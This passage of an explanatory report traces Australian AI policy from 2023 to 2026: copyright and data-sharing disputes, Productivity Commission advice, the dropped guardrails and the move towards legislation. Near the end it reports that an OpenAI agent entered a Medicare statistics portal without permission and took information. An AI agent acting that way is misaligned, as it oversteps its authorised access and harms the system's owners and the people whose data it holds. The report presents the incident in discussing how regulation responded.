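APRA AMCOS, which sells licences and so has an interest in the matter, later said that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Its claim fits the Commission's account, because a developer that trains overseas has little reason to buy an Australian licence. Three years of monitoring might show licensing markets growing elsewhere and very little licensing in Australia.

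### The copyright dispute in 2026

In April, without waiting three years, the government repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception (Copyright Agency, *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry*, 2026). By July, AI companies were proposing a fund for creators, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was seeking a legal way to train its models in Australia (So, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, 2026). Creators responded with an open letter that drew more than 7,000 signatures (AdNews, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations*, 2026).

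Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then promised that no company should train AI on Australian works "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Two months later, leaked proposals showed that his government was considering ways to allow training on local content, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

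In an October letter to Albanese, the News Media Alliance (2026) and other rightsholder groups objected to a reported plan to protect AI developers from copyright claims if the developers paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. The groups called the proposals a text and data mining exception "in all but name". The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), another rightsholder group, wrote in November that the government had released no draft law but was considering several options. One was a statutory licence, which lets developers use works without permission if they pay. Another was extended collective licensing, which lets a collecting society license works by creators who never joined it.

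On 24 November a parliamentary committee backed a new way of compensating artists, and the opposition Coalition supported a change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). The music industry remained opposed. By early December a large law firm was gauging interest in a class action over AI training, according to *AI is learning from creators’ work* (Bansal, 2026).

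The disagreement is now mostly about whether creators control the use of their work. A statutory licence would pay them but remove their right to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise. The Commission's analysis suggests a compromise that it did not propose, which is to limit a compulsory scheme to the open web, where individual deals are impractical. Extending the scheme to books and music would disrupt markets that the Commission wanted left alone.

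### Data held by businesses

Companies often keep data to themselves to avoid helping rivals or because they are unsure of their legal duties. The Commission says people typically assume, "without legal basis", that whoever collects data has an exclusive right to it. It wants policy to move beyond that idea. But a firm that must share everything has less reason to collect good data, and the Commission does not say in the paper how much exclusivity should remain.

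Australia's main tool for opening up private data is the Consumer Data Right, which lets bank and energy customers have their data sent to accredited companies. In 2024 the Commission doubted that this was the right tool for AI, because it releases data one customer at a time and much of the data useful for AI, such as supply-chain records, is not about consumers.

By December 2025 the Commission saw more potential in the scheme. It recommended simpler rules for banking and energy first, then lighter accreditation and technical standards so the scheme could spread to other industries. It estimated that a mature data-sharing system could add as much as A$10 billion to GDP. Simpler rules would make the scheme cheaper to use, but they would not on their own give access to the supply-chain records and other business data that the Commission had wanted for AI.

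### Government data and a national strategy

Governments hold a lot of useful data but often cannot share it even with each other, because their systems are incompatible or they lack agreed procedures. The *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* provides a legal basis for sharing between public bodies. The Commission wanted to extend the Act to trusted private organisations. It would start with accredited organisations that do policy and research work, and allow commercial uses later. The Commission saw healthcare as especially promising, because the datasets are large and the public benefit could be high.

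In one of the Commission's examples, a US county combined birth, justice and homelessness records to predict which newborns were at risk of abuse or neglect. The Commission reports "92% predictive value accuracy" in the pilot, but the figure needs caution. It could mean that 92 per cent of the families flagged were at risk, or that 92 per cent of all predictions were correct. The second result would be less impressive, because if 2 babies in 100 were at risk, a model that flagged nobody would be right 98 per cent of the time. The Commission does not say how many families the system wrongly flagged.

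By December 2025 King, who had worked on the 2024 papers, was leading a statutory review of the Act, as the Commission disclosed in its inquiry report. The role gave King, one of the people behind the proposal to extend the Act, a direct part in deciding what to recommend about it.

The Commission's largest proposal was a national data strategy, agreed by all Australian governments, that would set out who may use data and what rights people have over it. The federal government already had a strategy for its own agencies, but the Commission wanted one that also covered states, territories and businesses. It pointed out that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had ranked Australia among its worst performers on data availability, access and support for re-use. That ranking measures open government data, so it supports the case for better public data more than for new rules on private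 data.

The Commission did not repeat its proposal for a national strategy in its December 2025 recommendations, which concentrated on the Consumer Data Right and privacy law. Those changes are easier to make because the federal government can amend its own laws, while a national strategy needs every state and territory to agree.

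## How the papers were received and what Australian governments did

King made the papers' main argument about regulation before they came out. At a business summit in December 2023, he said that regulating large language models themselves meant "starting at the wrong end" and that overly strict laws would be hard to undo, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Australia should delay AI laws, productivity boss warns*. Nicole Gillespie, a management professor at the University of Queensland, told the same summit that Australians were uncertain about AI's effects and wanted independent regulation.

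### Reception in early 2024

The press presented the papers as a call for restraint. Startup Daily's *The Productivity Commission wants a light touch on AI regulation* (2024) treated them as a rebuke to "often histrionic public debate". *PC casts doubt on Australia's 'activist' AI support*, by How, concentrated on the Commission's doubts about sponsoring an AI industry. Government News' *Productivity Commission releases AI playbook for govt* called the regulation paper a "playbook" for government. These articles mostly summarised the papers and quoted King. Unions, business groups, academics and ministers made few direct responses, and the strong reactions came in August 2025, to a later report.

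The first public dispute was with the competition and corporate regulators. In May 2024 King said they were not doing enough to tell businesses how existing rules applied to AI (Davidson 2024, *Regulators Keeping Business in the Dark on AI*). This mattered because the Commission's case for relying on existing law assumes that firms can find out what that law requires. Two days later the regulators replied that businesses had all the information they needed to experiment lawfully (Smith 2024, *Financial Review AI Summit*).

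Later events suggest that firms did not have all the legal clarity and guidance they needed. In October, Treasury (2024) was reviewing how consumer law applied to AI, after submissions to an earlier consultation raised questions about this. The review found that the law's definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to make clear what each business in the AI supply chain must do. Better guidance from regulators could not have closed this gap in the law. *AI regulators should 'protect rather than break,' Australia's top antitrust official says* (Cropp, 2024) reported that the privacy regulator also promised guidance on AI that month.

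### The guardrails proposal

In May 2024 the Commission also made a submission to a Senate inquiry into AI adoption. The submission, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), mostly restated the three papers but also worked through a healthcare example. The Therapeutic Goods Administration usually exempts software from approval if it gives clinicians a recommendation without replacing their judgement. The Commission thought generative AI might have made this exemption too generous, because clinicians may defer to a system whose reasoning they cannot see.

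The Commission advised the government to re-examine the exemption and, if the risks were not under control, to issue guidance or clarify the exemption's scope. If that failed, the government should amend the TGA's existing rules before considering an AI-specific law. The example shows that the Commission's steps can lead to stricter regulation.

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would have required organisations to manage risks, test their models and be open about their use of data, among other duties. A month earlier, the department had published almost the same list as voluntary standards. The main difference was that the mandatory version required a formal assessment to show compliance.

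King responded later that month in an article, *The best way to regulate AI* (2024), which suggested that the best way might be "not to specifically regulate AI". In October the Commission made a formal submission, the Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), on the department's three options for putting the guardrails into law:

| Option | How it would work | The Commission's view |
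|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Amend existing laws field by field | Less disruption and duplication, and reform can be gradual |
| Framework | Add common definitions and measures that work through existing laws | Worth considering if it is more consistent and easy to amend |
| Whole-of-economy | Pass a new AI Act | Ruled out |

The Commission reached these views by applying its stepped approach. The first two options build on existing law, while a new Act is part of the last step. The Commission expected an Act to create overlaps between regulators and add to the burden on business. Courts would also have to decide what the Act covered, and a ruling in a competition case might not apply to healthcare.

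The department had warned that regulators might lack the money or technical skill to reform their own fields. The Commission replied that governments could solve this by funding regulators properly.

However, the steps do not rule out an AI Act by themselves. The Commission designed them for particular risks, and its submission did not apply all of them to any high-risk use. The government also had not finished reviewing whether existing law covered those uses. The Commission later argued that it was too early to design the guardrails without such reviews, and by the same standard it was too early to reject an Act. Its rejection rests instead on a presumption against new law, which is reasonable for a body that worries about regulatory costs.

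The Senate committee reached the opposite conclusion in November 2024, recommending a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, in line with the third option. It also wanted the definition of high-risk AI to explicitly include general-purpose models.

### A harder line in the 2025 inquiry

In December 2024 Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Commission to conduct five inquiries into productivity, including one on data and digital technology. In that inquiry, the Commission reasoned about AI regulation largely as it had in the 2024 papers.

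By August 2025, the Commission had become more specific about what the government should do. In its interim report that month, it told the government to finish and publish its gap analyses, which are reviews of whether existing law covers the harms AI may cause or worsen, and to immediately begin any relevant reviews that had not started. It wanted the government to pause the mandatory guardrails in the meantime. In its final report, the Commission named both the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of regulation that should be a last resort.

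It had three objections to the guardrails:

- They applied to all high-risk uses without considering whether existing law, or new technology-neutral law, could deal with the risk.
- They could treat every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, including common tools such as ChatGPT.
- They regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm.

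The objection about general-purpose models was fair, but the department could have addressed it by setting a suitable threshold. The objection to regulating processes is weaker than it looks, because the Commission presents the TGA's review of its own rules as a model for other agencies, and the TGA already imposes similar process requirements on medical devices. The remaining concern is that new rules would duplicate existing ones, which would not apply in fields that have no such requirements.

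The Commission was happy for the guardrails to stay voluntary, although it had been sceptical of voluntary codes in 2024. It noted that larger organisations already followed similar practices. For them, the main extra cost of mandatory guardrails would probably have been the formal assessments.

The Human Technology Institute suggested a quick review of existing law while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission wanted the reviews finished first, so that the designers of any new rules would know how those rules fitted with existing law. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply without an overarching AI law. The Commission accepted that AI could make it harder to establish who is legally responsible for harm, but thought the guardrails would solve only some of these problems.

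The inquiry's main evidence that regulation can hold back innovation came from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Commission cited studies in which the number of new apps fell by half and technology venture investment fell by 24 per cent compared with the United States. But the GDPR is technology-neutral, because it applies to personal data whatever technology processes it. The studies therefore suggest that broad and demanding rules can hold back innovation, but they do not show that AI-specific rules do so more than technology-neutral ones.

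Some businesses told the inquiry that uncertainty about the guardrails was holding back AI. An industry association described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment, and the accounting software company MYOB wanted to know the proposal's status and timing. The government could have reduced this uncertainty by either dropping the guardrails or passing them, though if it had passed them, firms would still have had to learn how courts interpreted the new law.

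### Reactions to the interim report

The interim report drew far more public comment than the 2024 papers had. King promoted it by warning that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve" (Cyber Daily, *Chalmers & Productivity Commission bullish on AI, but others not so sure*). The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) said the Commission had "swallowed the arguments of large multinational tech companies" (Pollock 2025, *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*). It also argued that productivity gains depend on trained and fairly paid workers, and that those workers should share in the gains.

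The media union MEAA rejected the pause on the guardrails. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) also disputed the assumption that higher productivity leads to higher wages. This objection is more basic, because even an accurate forecast of AI's productivity gains would not show who receives them.

The Business Council of Australia's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation* supported using existing laws. The council's chief executive, Bran Black, said nearly 30 industry groups backed the approach. CPA Australia, an accounting body, also thought the framework sensible, but called the report a "missed opportunity" because it offered small businesses no incentives to adopt technology. This criticism challenged the Commission's long-held view that most adoption needs little help from government.

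Daswin de Silva of La Trobe University criticised the report for not comparing Australia with economies that had already regulated AI. Lev Bromberg, a law lecturer at the same university, supported the gap analyses but thought that they and the guardrails could inform each other. Bromberg warned that if the government waited, existing regulators might fail to notice or address serious harms.

The final report compared the 38 OECD countries. Those without AI-specific laws accounted for 49 per cent of the group's GDP, and those with broad laws for 35 per cent. This supports the Commission's claim that there is no international consensus. It does not answer de Silva's question about what Australia would give up, because the comparison does not measure the laws' effects.

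### The National AI Plan

The Australian Government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Two days earlier, the Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) had reported that ministers would rely on existing laws, which meant dropping the mandatory guardrails. But in the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, ministers promised "targeted laws where needed".

The government had also announced an AI Safety Institute in November, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute would monitor risks and work with regulators. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that the ACTU expected it to help hold technology companies accountable.

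The plan was close to what the Commission had advised, and the Commission welcomed it, but that does not show that the papers influenced the government. The Commission did have access to the people making the decision. It consulted Treasury, the industry department and the Prime Minister's department while preparing the 2024 papers, according to its *Public engagement*. Yet seven months after the papers came out, the industry department proposed the mandatory guardrails and offered an AI Act as one way to enforce them, so any influence the papers had was slow.

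The interim report is more likely to have influenced the government's decision to drop the guardrails, since the decision came four months after the Commission told it to pause them. The final report is dated eight days after the plan, so it came too late to influence that decision.

Other causes could explain the decision. Business groups were campaigning for the same outcome, and the government wanted to attract AI investment. Canada's AI bill had lapsed, Britain's had stalled and the United States had no federal AI law, so ministers were under less pressure to follow the EU.

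The government was also using existing law before the papers could have had much effect. Treasury's consumer law review responded to questions raised in the 2023 consultation. In August 2024 the government amended the Criminal Code so that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers both real and AI-generated images. The Commission later praised this amendment as technology-neutral. The Commission's advice may have matched the way Australian governments usually make law as much as it changed their minds. Cabinet records might show how much each factor mattered, but they are not public.

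The government repeated its position in its response to the Senate committee, tabled on 1 April 2026. It said established laws would remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks (Australian Government, 2026). The government gave the AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but said the institute would not itself be a regulator.

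The gap analyses were still incomplete. Treasury, the health department and the TGA had finished theirs. The TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate", though terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" might need new definitions. A review of the model workplace safety laws was still considering AI in April. In December 2025 the Commission noted that the Reserve Bank and the financial regulator APRA were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews. The government dropped the guardrails before it had finished the reviews, which the Commission had wanted to use to judge whether guardrails were necessary.

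### The turn towards legislation in 2026

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the government would legislate national AI standards. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft them, and a bill would reach Parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Albanese said the response to AI had so far been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and the country now needed a coordinated approach. Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs an AI governance centre at the University of Sydney, was not surprised by the change, because voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

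The first proposals were mainly about infrastructure. Operators of large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies and minimise their water use. In September 2026, the Prime Minister's department (PM&C) asked for views on large data centres and AI training in a consultation paper, *Getting it right*. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the paper covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and proposed safety conditions for training the most advanced models, including a duty to report incidents.

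The government also continued to work on broader laws. On 20 July it listed further reforms in privacy, workplace safety and consumer protection, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The list included a legislated digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms. This duty is closer to the kind of rule the Commission prefers, because it would apply to online services whether or not they use AI.

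A security breach then pushed the government towards regulating AI developers directly. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a public-facing Medicare statistics portal without permission and took information. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, so the breach cannot have caused the July change of policy. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that Albanese announced an AI safety regulator on 10 November. The regulator would enforce standards for every company that develops the most advanced models and wants to operate in Australia.

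These companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, assess serious risks and report incidents quickly. They would also have to accept independent evaluations and publish information about their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and the new regulator could impose "significant penalties", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find enough skilled people to do this work. The Commission had raised the same concern about regulators in 2024.

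The breach exposed a possible gap in the law, because it was unclear whether OpenAI had committed an offence. Criminal law often depends on what a person knew or intended, and that test is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in without being told to. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by their models.

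The Commission's steps support at least part of this response. The agent had caused an incident, its developer had the most control over it, and existing law might not have covered what happened. The Commission's next step would be to change the criminal law. The regulator is harder to reconcile with the Commission's advice, because the planned duties apply to advanced models whatever people use them for. Albanese also called Australia "the first mover in this space", but the Commission had advised the country to follow the rules of larger markets.

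By early December 2026 the government had released draft privacy and digital duty of care bills, but the national standards were not due in Parliament until 2027. A smaller change will take effect first, on 10 December. It will require organisations covered by the *Privacy Act 1988* to disclose in their privacy policies when any computer program, including AI, makes or substantially helps make decisions that could significantly affect people. According to the privacy regulator's guidance, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having a person review the result.
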